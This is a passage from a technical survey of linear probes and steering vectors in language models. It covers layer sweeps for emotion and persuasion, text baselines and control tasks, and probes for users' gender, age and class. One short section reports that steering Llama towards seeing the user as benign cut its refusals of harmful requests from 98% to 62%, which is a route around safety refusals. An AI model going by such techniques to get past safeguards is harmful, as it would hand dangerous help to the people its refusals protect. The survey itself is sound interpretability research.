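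The choice of token also changes the curve's shape. When the probe reads an average over tokens, the curve starts well above chance, because the average at level 0 already contains information about which words occur. When it reads the last token of a fixed template, the curve starts at chance, because that token is the same in every example. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), hidden states for different emotions overlapped completely at the last token of the prompt and formed distinct clusters only from layer 9. Such a rise partly reflects how many layers it takes for attention heads to move information to that token, and the same information may have been readable at other tokens in much earlier layers.

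### Where different concepts peak

Jaipersaud and colleagues compared layers on their own generated conversations and on DailyPersuasion, and found that middle-to-late layers transferred best. They chose layer 26. GPT models wrote both datasets, so the comparison doesn't show which layer is best for human conversations.

Layer sweeps for emotion give widely different results. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to separate pairs of emotions in Reddit comments. The probes performed best near the middle of one model and late in another. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes on audio or images and tested them on text, and the best layer ranged from an early one to the last.

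*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports near-perfect probes for empathy in three models. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) studies the jealousy people feel when someone outperforms them, along with two of its causes: the other person's superiority and how much the activity matters to one's self-image.

| Study | Concept | Model | Position | Best layer | Depth |
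|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaipersaud and colleagues | Persuasion outcome | Llama-3.2-3B | After each turn | 26 | About 0.9 |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Ten emotions | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Average over tokens | 11 of 28 | 0.39 |
| Choi and Weber | Pairs of emotions | Gemma-2-9B | Average over tokens | 20 of 42 | 0.48 |
| Choi and Weber | Pairs of emotions | Mistral-7B | Average over tokens | 27 of 32 | 0.84 |
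| Wang, Dang and colleagues | Five emotions, transfer to text | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Average over tokens | Last of 28 | 1.00 |
| Wang, Dang and colleagues | Five emotions, transfer to text | Phi-4-Multimodal | Average over tokens | 25 of 32 | 0.81 |
| Wang, Dang and colleagues | Five emotions, transfer to text | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Average over tokens | 10 of 36 | 0.29 |
| *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* | Empathy | Phi-3, Qwen, Dolphin | – | 12, 16, 8 | – |
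| Shou and Guan | Jealousy and its causes | Eight models | Last token before a judgement | Middle to late | – |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 emotions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Individual tokens | Chosen layer | About 0.67 |

Sofroniew and colleagues chose the depth listed for Claude because layers around it seemed to represent the emotion relevant to the model's next words, not because accuracy peaked there.

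Some of the other peaks are barely higher than the rest of the layers. In Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy was above 90% at every layer, while in Mistral-7B it ranged from about 55% to 89%. The empathy probes had AUROCs of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.996, which are too close to the maximum to allow much comparison between layers. Scores for random directions at Phi-3's layer 12 also varied widely, with one in twenty above 0.857. This spread suggests a very small test set, and Dolphin's 96.7% accuracy matches 29 correct answers out of 30.

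The near-perfect accuracy for jealousy in the late layers may reflect the answer the model is about to give. Shou and Guan ended each prompt with a request for a judgement, such as whether the other person's advantage was high or low, and probed the hidden state just before the answer. They also kept only the pairs of scenarios that the model judged correctly.

The models in the first two rows of the table are nearly the same, but emotion was most readable at layer 11 and persuasion at layer 26. This gap may have little to do with persuasion, because the methods also differed. The persuasion probe read the end of a turn, while the emotion probe averaged over a whole text, and the researchers chose one layer for transfer and the other for accuracy on similar data. Nobody has run both concepts through the same procedure, so the gap doesn't show that persuasion is more abstract or takes more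 layers to compute.

### From wording to context in Claude

Changing one word and following the effect through the layers shows more clearly which layers carry the signal than comparing accuracy peaks does. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with emotion vectors they had computed from stories at each layer.

In two versions of a prompt, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The user then describes tomorrow's anniversary party in the same words in both versions, but the two need different replies. In early layers, the "happy" scores for the two versions differ most at the changed word and hardly at all during the party description. In late layers, the difference is largest at "throwing", continues at a lower level through the party details, and is pronounced at the colon after "Assistant".

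In another prompt, a cheerful user says they took Tylenol, no longer feel pain and want help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. Early layers show no clear difference at the digit that differs between the two versions. In later layers the "terrified" score is higher for the dangerous dose, and the difference peaks at the colon. The user expresses no fear, so a monitor that treats every score on the user's turn as the user's feeling would get this case wrong. The researchers interpret the score as the model's assessment of the situation.

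They also compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. At the emotion word, the two versions score similarly in early layers, but the negated version's score drops almost to zero by the late layers. Even early layers distinguish the two at "now", the last word of the user's statement, while at the colon the distinction appears only in later layers. The depth at which the model handles "not" therefore varies with the token.

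The last experiment used 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At each person's second mention, which may be only a word like "her", both emotions score low in early layers. In later layers, the score for that person's emotion rises while the score for the other person's stays low. This fits the researchers' suggestion that attention heads retrieve a character's emotion when it is needed.

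Early layers seem to follow the local wording, while later ones bring in context and prepare the reply. The emotion the model represents at a given token changes with depth much more than the similarities between emotion vectors, which were fairly stable across 14 layers, especially from the early-middle layers onwards.

The anniversary and Tylenol results each come from a single template. A low score in an early layer also doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the layer could encode it in a form that the emotion vector doesn't capture.

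### Why a peak doesn't locate the computation

If layer 8 encodes in the residual stream that the user has given way, a probe may be able to read this at every later layer too. The probe might perform best at layer 15 because other information interferes less there, even though layer 15 did nothing with the information about the user. If later layers mostly pass the information on, one would expect a plateau like the one Bollepally and colleagues found.

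A probe's accuracy can also rise at a later layer that adds no information. In the story of Noor and the milk, if a layer encodes separately whether a statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, a linear probe for whether she believes the statement can reach at most 75% accuracy. If the next layer combines the two facts, accuracy can rise to 100%. The increase shows where Noor's belief became linearly readable, but the model had already computed both facts by an earlier layer.

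Accuracy can fall again near the final layer for a similar reason. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) probed two models at five depths and found that accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers and dropped slightly at the last one. It suggests that the last layer is specialised for predicting the next token, which makes the emotion less distinct.

High probe accuracy in early layers can also be misleading. Some of Shou and Guan's probes did very well in the first few layers but failed when applied to later ones. The researchers suspect that these probes relied on superficial cues such as sentence length. That explanation is plausible, but the failure in later layers is weak evidence for it, because a model could represent the same concept along different directions at different depths. Testing each early probe on new kinds of text, at the layer where it was trained, would be more informative.

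Attention patterns don't show where a model computes a concept either. Bollepally and colleagues found that while Llama was writing replies, emotional words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the user's other words, mostly in layers 10–15. These layers overlap with the plateau in probe accuracy. But Bollepally and colleagues used the emotion directions from layer 11 to pick the emotional words, so the two results aren't independent, and they caution that attention doesn't show what caused the reply. To find where a model computes something, researchers have to intervene, as Sahin and colleagues did when they swapped the outputs of individual heads.

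### Combining layers

If the best layer is partly a matter of luck, a probe can instead combine all the layers. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor at each layer and extracted one or more concept directions from it. They then projected each layer's hidden state onto that layer's directions and trained a final classifier on the projections from all layers.

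They favour a non-linear method for both stages but also report results with ordinary linear regression. These are the linear regression accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B on four tests of detecting hallucinations (false or made-up content) or questions likely to cause them.

| Test | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| HaluEval, general | 78.6% | 84.0% |
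| FAVA | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6% | 63.7% |

Combining layers produced the largest gain on the general HaluEval test, where the researchers reused directions learned from question answering. Combining layers may therefore help most when the test differs from the training data, but one result is weak evidence for that. The apparent loss on HaluEval-Wild could easily be noise, since that test had only 50 examples.

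None of these tests involves a social concept. Combining layers wouldn't fix a probe that classifies a friendly goodbye as persuasion, because information about the goodbye is available at every layer.

### Tracing what feeds a probe direction

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, look for the computations that produce a probe's score. They replace the MLP in each layer with a *transcoder*, a network trained to rebuild the MLP's output from a small number of active features:

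MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here f₁ is the activity of the first feature, d₁ is the direction it writes to, and b is a constant. Because the contributions are summed, researchers can trace how much each feature contributes to the probe score θ · h, both directly and through features in later layers. Such tracing normally starts from the model's score for its next token, but starting from the probe score instead gives a graph of the features that make a concept readable in a particular text.

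One study probed two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning. For each concept, it picked the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most steeply and called this the "belief point". In Gemma, which has 26 layers, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama, which has 16, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness. The term is too strong, because the scores of negative examples could rise at the same layer, and the probe would then be no better at telling the two apart.

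The researchers then compared the graph for the probe with the graph for the next token and removed the features that appeared in only one of them. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next token's graph changed that token every time and left the score at 101.8. A probe can therefore detect toxicity through computations that don't affect the next word. For instance, when a harassment report quotes an insult, the model may just continue with "removed".

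The separation was less clean for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe's features lowered the score by less than a third and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama, it had almost no effect on the score. The method also favours finding a separation, because it selected features that were missing from the other graph. It checked only the next token, so the toxicity features might still affect what the model writes a sentence later.

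The shape of the graphs also predicted which layers had accurate probes, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for depth alone. In accurate layers, a few strong features contributed most of the signal. Palit and colleagues' method could help explain the odd behaviour of the persuasion probe, although they didn't study persuasion. If the probe's score rises at "Have a nice day!", a graph could show whether the rise comes from features for politeness or for agreement.

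### The best layer for steering

Wang, Dang and colleagues concluded that it is a mistake to steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate, as researchers often do. In Qwen2.5-Omni, their probe was most accurate at layer 27, the last layer. They steered the model towards joy and used a separate classifier to measure the probability of joy in its text. Steering at layer 27 raised that probability by only 0.02, the same as a random direction did, while steering at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55.

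The paper presents this as a 26-fold difference, but that figure compares four layers with one and divides by a number that may be zero. A fairer comparison is with layer 18 alone, where the increase was 0.15. Steering at the last layer is also a poor test of the general rule, because there are no later layers to process the change.

The full sweep is better evidence. Steering had almost no effect at either end of the model and worked best at layer 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness. Averaged over emotions, the best steering layer was 7 layers from the best probing layer in Qwen, 10 in Phi-4 and 9 in MiniCPM. Even so, steering tended to work somewhat better at layers where probes were more accurate, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.55. Probing and steering also used different vectors, since the probes were classifiers chosen for transfer from audio and images, while the steering directions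 were differences of averages.

I put little weight on the paper's claim that the best steering depth is the same across architectures. The three peaks lie between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, but three randomly chosen depths would fall within a range that narrow about one time in six. In MiniCPM, steering towards joy at four layers had no clear effect, so the location of its peak means little.

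Shou and Guan found more agreement between probing and steering. Steering along directions for the causes of jealousy worked best in the middle-to-late layers, where their probes were also accurate. In Gemma-3-12B, it worked consistently from layer 23 onwards, while steering along a direction for the day of the week had little effect. But their probes were close to perfect throughout this region, so probe accuracy had no distinct peak to compare with the layers where steering worked best.

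#### Predicting it from the model's own output

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a measure that needs no trained probe. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Applying W to the hidden state of an earlier layer is called the *logit lens*, and it shows which token the model would choose if it stopped there. The main measure in Billa's *Linear Accessibility Profile* is the accuracy of these early answers:

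A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the top-scoring token in W · norm(h_ℓ) is correct

where norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output. The reasoning is that steering with a direction d changes the token scores by roughly W · d, so it should work where the concept is already lined up with the tokens that express it.

Billa tested this on concepts with one-token answers, such as capitals and simple sums. Across 24 pairs of answer classes, a concept's highest A predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest A gave at least 99.7% of the best available effect for four of five broader concepts. For the fifth, geography, that layer was three layers away from the best one and gave 0.1% of the best effect.

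Probe accuracy did not identify the layers where steering worked. A trained logistic regression scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. This result is stronger evidence against choosing the steering layer by probe accuracy than the results from the three multimodal models, because it doesn't depend on where a noisy curve happens to peak.

The profile also includes two measures that help explain failures. The first is the gap between A and the accuracy of a non-linear probe. A large gap means the information is present but not lined up with the output, so adding a difference of averages is unlikely to work. The second is how much a small random change at a layer alters the final token scores. If even random changes have large effects, steering results will be hard to predict.

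It's unclear whether the profile would work for social concepts. A joyful reply has no single correct next token, and using the emotion's name as a stand-in would probably fail. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang, Dang and colleagues found that the emotion word ranked around 10,000th among possible tokens until layer 22, then jumped to the top two at layer 23. Steering worked best at layers 17 to 20, but A would be close to zero before layer 23, so someone using the profile would steer at layer 23 or later. A direction may change the tone of a whole passage at layers well before the one where the emotion word becomes a likely next token.

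Persuasion might be easier to test, because one can ask the model whether the other person was won over and look for "yes" or "no" at each layer. One could then predict where adding the persuasion direction should change the model's answer. The right layer for making the model argue more persuasively might be different, and finding it would require a separate steering sweep with random directions as a control.

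## How much the wording alone predicts

A probe at any layer can only find information that was in the conversation. If someone writes "my husband thinks I should see a doctor", a probe on a model's hidden states may identify the user as a woman, but a program that only counts words may do so too. The score of such a program is called the *text baseline*.

### The text already holds the information

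To prove that hidden states hold exactly as much information about a label as the text does, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* measures information as the drop in uncertainty about a label T once X is known:

I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X)

where H is uncertainty in bits. If half of all users are women, H(T) is 1 bit before anyone reads the conversation, and close to 0 after the message about the husband.

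The model computes its hidden states, R, from the text, S. Computation can't add information about the user, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). The proof also assumes that no two texts produce the same hidden states. One could then, in principle, recover the text from the hidden states, so I(T; R) can't be smaller than I(T; S) either. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much people's messages reveal about their gender, and nothing about the model.

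The paper also subtracts what simpler features provide, by comparing BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT was better for predicting parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did worse in Turkish, even though its hidden states also identify the word and so can't contain less information than fastText's vectors. The classifier learned more easily from the simpler vectors. Any comparison between a probe and a baseline has this weakness, because it measures what two classifiers learned from limited data.

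### Random labels as a control

The random-label test mentioned earlier comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) and measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. "Love" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere, whether a sentence used it as a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

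*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the neural network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 on random ones. Linear probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover near the input.

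*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticises control tasks because their ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on random tags and so looked unselective, although its other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. But hidden states also identify words, which is most of what the control task requires.

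In control tasks for conversations, the random labels have to follow some structure that conversations share. Each conversation occurs only once, so a probe otherwise couldn't predict random labels for new ones, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem with probes that predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier positions in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gave every position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by 0.28 AUROC on average in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen-2.5-7B. A probe for users' gender could similarly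 be compared with one trained on labels shuffled among conversations on the same topic, and any advantage over that control couldn't come from the topic.

A probe's accuracy on a user attribute could still come from a single word, such as "husband". A probe that detects this word will do well on real labels and badly on shuffled ones, so it will be highly selective. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This is too strong for user attributes, because high selectivity rules out memorisation but not reliance on informative words.

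### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one, and so on. The total is

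L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of categories, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next.

Without a probe, encoding the labels of 1,000 conversations as "man" or "woman" takes 1,000 bits. If 100 conversations are enough to train a probe that gives every later label a probability of 0.9, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 conversations, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the pattern the first learned is much clearer. A second version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights instead, and the two versions agreed closely.

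Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a neural network as the probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, which don't use context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the code length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. At layer 1, the code lengths were 470 and 85 kilobits. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed with the random seed, while their code lengths stayed well apart.

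Description length thus measures how accessible a label is without requiring the researcher to find the right probe size. But it has the same limitation as selectivity. A probe that only needs to detect "husband" learns quickly and has few important weights, so its code is short. To find out whether the model made the label more accessible, one would also have to compute the code length for word counts.

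### What Llama's hidden states reveal about the user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Meta's open chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B to identify the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They wanted to show users, next to the chat window, what the model had inferred about them.

They found no suitable chatbot conversations with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama itself write 13,900 of them, each with a user who had an assigned attribute. They told the models to make the attribute show. For example, the instructions for gender included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

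They trained two kinds of probe. For a *reading probe*, they added the beginning of a chatbot message, "I think the gender of this user is", and used the hidden state at its last token. For a *control probe*, they used the hidden state at the last token of the user's final message, where the model is about to write an ordinary reply. The name refers to controlling the model, not to control tasks. At their best layers, reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate and control probes were 91% to 96% accurate.

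Asking Llama worked less well. When a user message asked what the user's gender was, Llama declined to guess in 88% of conversations. Making it complete the sentence "I think the gender of this user is", with the options listed, gave 86% accuracy for gender, but this method was only 45% accurate for education.

Chen and colleagues argue that the probes aren't just picking up the conversation's wording, because accuracy generally rises with depth. This argument is weak, because the reading probe uses the last token of a fixed template, where accuracy has to start at chance. Accuracy would rise in the same way even if attention heads carried only a trace of the word "husband" to that token.

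A test on human writing is better evidence. Chen and colleagues gave Llama five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known and applied the probes without retraining them. Balanced accuracy, which counts men and women equally, was 0.85 for the reading probe and 0.70 for the control probe. A word classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations might also transfer to Reddit, so the 0.85 still needs to be compared with that classifier's accuracy.

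In a study with 19 participants, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

### Word counts do about as well

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained an ordinary text classifier on the same synthetic conversations. Its inputs were weighted counts of single words, pairs of words, and strings of two to four characters.

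| Attribute | Guessing | Text baseline | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the 95% interval of the text baseline, and every control probe falls below the baseline itself. Using only the user's turns gave similar results (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in what the imagined users wrote rather than in the chatbot's replies.

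The word-counting baseline for age agreed with the assigned labels 98% of the time, compared with only 88% for GPT-4 when Chen and colleagues had it guess the users' ages. GPT-4 mostly confused neighbouring groups such as children and adolescents, whereas a classifier trained on the labels can learn where the generating models set the boundaries between groups. The baseline may also have learned habits of those models that have little to do with age.

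#### Headroom

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. One is the text baseline B, and the other is a ceiling C, the best score the full input could support. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe with score S recovers is

U = (S − B) / (C − B)

Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, the reading probe gives

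U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

and for education

U = (0.96 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) = −0.01 / 0.03 = −0.33

Garg reports 0.27 and −0.24, using unrounded scores. Rounding the scores can change −0.24 to −0.33, because U is unstable when the baseline is near the maximum score. The baseline for gender has a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.94, and U falls from 0.45 to 0 across that interval. A difference of two percentage points is also only about ten of the 480 conversations Chen and colleagues used to validate the gender probes. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw scores in this case.

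A baseline is an estimate, so subtracting it adds its error to the result. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark. Allowing for the uncertainty in the subtracted baseline raised one result's p-value from 0.0075, which looks significant, to 0.0745.

Headroom is more useful where the words reveal less. Garg applied the same analysis to Marks and Tegmark's truth probes. A text classifier trained on statements about which number is larger or smaller scored at chance (0.49) on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97. The probes therefore recovered 0.48 of the 0.51 between the classifier's score and a perfect score, or 94% of the headroom. The emotion probe that Bollepally and colleagues trained on Llama falls in between, recovering 20% of the headroom above word counts if the ceiling is 1.

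#### What the comparison leaves open

Garg says these accuracies neither establish nor rule out that Llama represents its user's attributes. A model that represented its user in detail would also score close to 0.97 on these conversations, because scores can't go much higher. The same doubt applies to the persuasion probes, which were also trained on conversations that GPT models wrote to order.

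The problem comes mostly from the instruction to make the attribute show, but the conversations that Llama wrote are less affected. The text baseline for gender was 0.77 on these, compared with 0.95 on the ones GPT-3.5 wrote. A probe could therefore beat the baseline by up to 0.23, about three times as much as in the combined data. The published probe scores combine both sources, but the conversations are public, so someone could score the gender probe on the Llama-written ones alone.

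### The reply from steering

Chen and colleagues have a second line of evidence, which word counts don't undermine. They wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they generated two replies while steering Llama towards contrasting attributes, such as "female" and "male". They then asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its attribute. Guessing would be right half the time.

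| Direction from | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

Adding the directions to Llama's hidden states shifts its answers towards those suited to a particular kind of user. The text baseline accounts for nearly all of the probes' accuracy, but it can't account for these shifts, because a text classifier's weights are for words and can't be added to hidden states. The researchers hadn't expected some of the shifts. When asked about getting to Hawaii, Llama at first mentioned both direct and connecting flights, but when steered towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

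The steering results also show that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its direction steered the model. The control probes steered better than the reading probes for all four attributes, even though they were less accurate and fell below the text baseline. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the control probes were trained on hidden states from just before Llama answered many kinds of requests, while the reading probes were trained only on hidden states from the task of naming an attribute.

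The steering results still don't establish the original claim that the probe's output shows what the model believes about the user. The gender direction comes from conversations full of gendered words and topics, so it could represent something like "feminine subject matter". Adding it would then make Llama more likely to mention dresses and makeup even if Llama had no representation of the user. Successful steering also doesn't show that Llama relies on this direction when it isn't being steered.

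In Chen and colleagues' user study, the probe was wrong about the user in several cases but matched how the model was behaving. For example, the dashboard classified one man as a woman while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. This hints that the probe sometimes tracks the model's apparent view of the user. Such errors are worth collecting systematically because they show where that view differs from the facts. They can't rule out an effect of wording alone, since an unusual message could mislead the probe and the model in the same way.

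### Training on stated attributes, testing on hints

The text baseline's accuracy falls if the test data contain none of the cues in the training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class outright, then tested the probes on prompts in which users gave only a name, an occupation or a preference. A word classifier trained on "I'm a woman" learns nothing about the word "nurse", so it would have little basis for predicting gender from "I'm a nurse".

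The training prompts also mentioned other people with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." The sentence "I'm rich, my neighbor is poor" contains the same words, so single-word counts are identical for both. Counts of word pairs could distinguish them, because "I'm poor" occurs in only one. Still, the design requires the probe to track whose attribute it is, which matters for any concept that belongs to one party in a conversation.

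In Magistral, a French model with 24 billion parameters, the probes identified the usual gender of a first name with an AUROC of 0.989 and the most common race for a last name with an AUROC of 0.984. For occupations, the gender scores tracked the share of women in each job in the United States, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class scores tracked hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

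The probes had no examples linking nurses to women, so this association must come from the model. That is much better evidence than 94% accuracy on conversations written to reveal the answer. But the association may not be about the user. Older word vectors also encode gender stereotypes about jobs, so a probe could succeed by picking up the feminine associations of "nurse", whoever the nurse is. One useful test would be to run the same probe on the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. Another would be to have the user write "my brother is a nurse", which should not change the user's gender score.

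### Testing across text generators

When a language model generates the data, a probe may learn that model's writing style. To check for this, Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's. Accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 on the combined data. Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the generating model's style.

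That explanation fits age and status better than gender. A classifier trained and tested on Llama's conversations scored 0.93 for age and 0.97 for status, so switching generators lowered the scores by 5 and 7 points. For gender it scored 0.77, so the switch lowered the score by one point. Llama's simulated men and women seem harder to tell apart whatever the training data.

*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* mainly tests linear probes on text from a different generator than the one used for training. The study had language models write 903 requests for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Each request mentions someone's demographic details, either as incidental paperwork or in a way that subtly presents them as relevant to the decision. In the main test, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for a bag of words (a classifier that counts words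 and ignores their order) and 0.71 to 0.72 for general-purpose sentence embeddings. By Garg's formula, (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), the probes recovered 61% of the headroom.

This margin is much more convincing than any in the table of user attributes. It may also make sense for this concept, because whether a detail is incidental depends on how it relates to the rest of the request. Some of the margin could still come from wording. The character strings and word pairs that Garg used would make a stronger baseline than a bag of words, and generators working from similar instructions may share some cues. The study calls its evidence preliminary and makes no claim about bias as people would judge it.

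### The model's own answers as labels

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) took their labels from the model itself, because a model's belief about its user may differ from the truth. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including gender, income, trust in AI and whether the user means harm, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. The training data were about 58,000 texts, roughly half real conversations and half prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

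They then trained two matrices, A and B. A compresses the hidden state h at the last token of a conversation to 128 numbers, and B adds those numbers to the hidden state of a second copy of the model, which sees only the question:

v = A h

h′ = h₂ + B v

where h₂ is the second copy's own hidden state. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers as the model that read the conversation. Everything the second copy learns about the user has to pass through v.

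Holmov and colleagues compared directions by their effects. They steered three models with about 8 billion parameters towards a different answer, such as from "male" to "female", and counted how often the answer changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed 78% of the time with a direction computed from v, 21% with an ordinary difference of averages from the hidden states, and 13% with a random direction of the same length. In Qwen3-8B, a random direction changed 27% of the answers and the learned one only about twice as many, so not all of the changes with the learned direction can be credited to the method.

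The learned directions, such as the one for gender, aren't very specific to their attributes. Steering one attribute in Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve, compared with 13% for random directions. Some spillover is reasonable, since changing the model's estimate of a user's education may also change its estimate of their income.

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on stated attributes work on natural conversations. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on prompts with explicit statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. These scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each category. This seems to conflict with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results, but the two studies use different attributes, labels and scoring measures. Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 depends on the classification threshold, so a probe could rank users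 correctly in natural conversations and still put most of them on the same side of a threshold fitted to explicit statements. A user who mentions a job also gives a clearer hint than one who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

For reading attributes, the study compared its probes with probes on random vectors, which contain nothing about the conversation and are much easier to beat than a text baseline. It also lacks a text baseline for one of its most striking results, that a user's position along the "intent" direction predicts whether Llama will refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.94. All 390 requests came from a set of forbidden questions, and their wording may predict refusal nearly as well.

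The steering version of that experiment avoids the problem by holding the words constant. Llama refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% when steered towards representing the user as benign. Steering towards a different gender had about as little effect as steering in a random direction. The evidence that steering reduced refusals is stronger than the evidence that perceived intent was the cause, because the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Steering may have changed a general representation of the user as friendly or hostile, of which intent is only one part.

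## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A text baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy the wording could explain. To find out whether the model uses the information the probe reads, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output. They can remove the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, increase it, or replace it with the component from another conversation. Each method can give misleading results, as a model small enough to check by hand shows.

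### A model with two features

Suppose a customer-service model has hidden states with only two numbers. The first is 1 if the customer is angry, and the second is 1 if the customer writes in capitals. The model apologises whenever the first number is above 0.5 and ignores the second. Angry customers tend to write in capitals, so 100 conversations might look like this:

| Customer | Conversations | Hidden state | Apology? |
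|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, capitals | 45 | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Angry, no capitals | 5 | (1, 0) | Yes |
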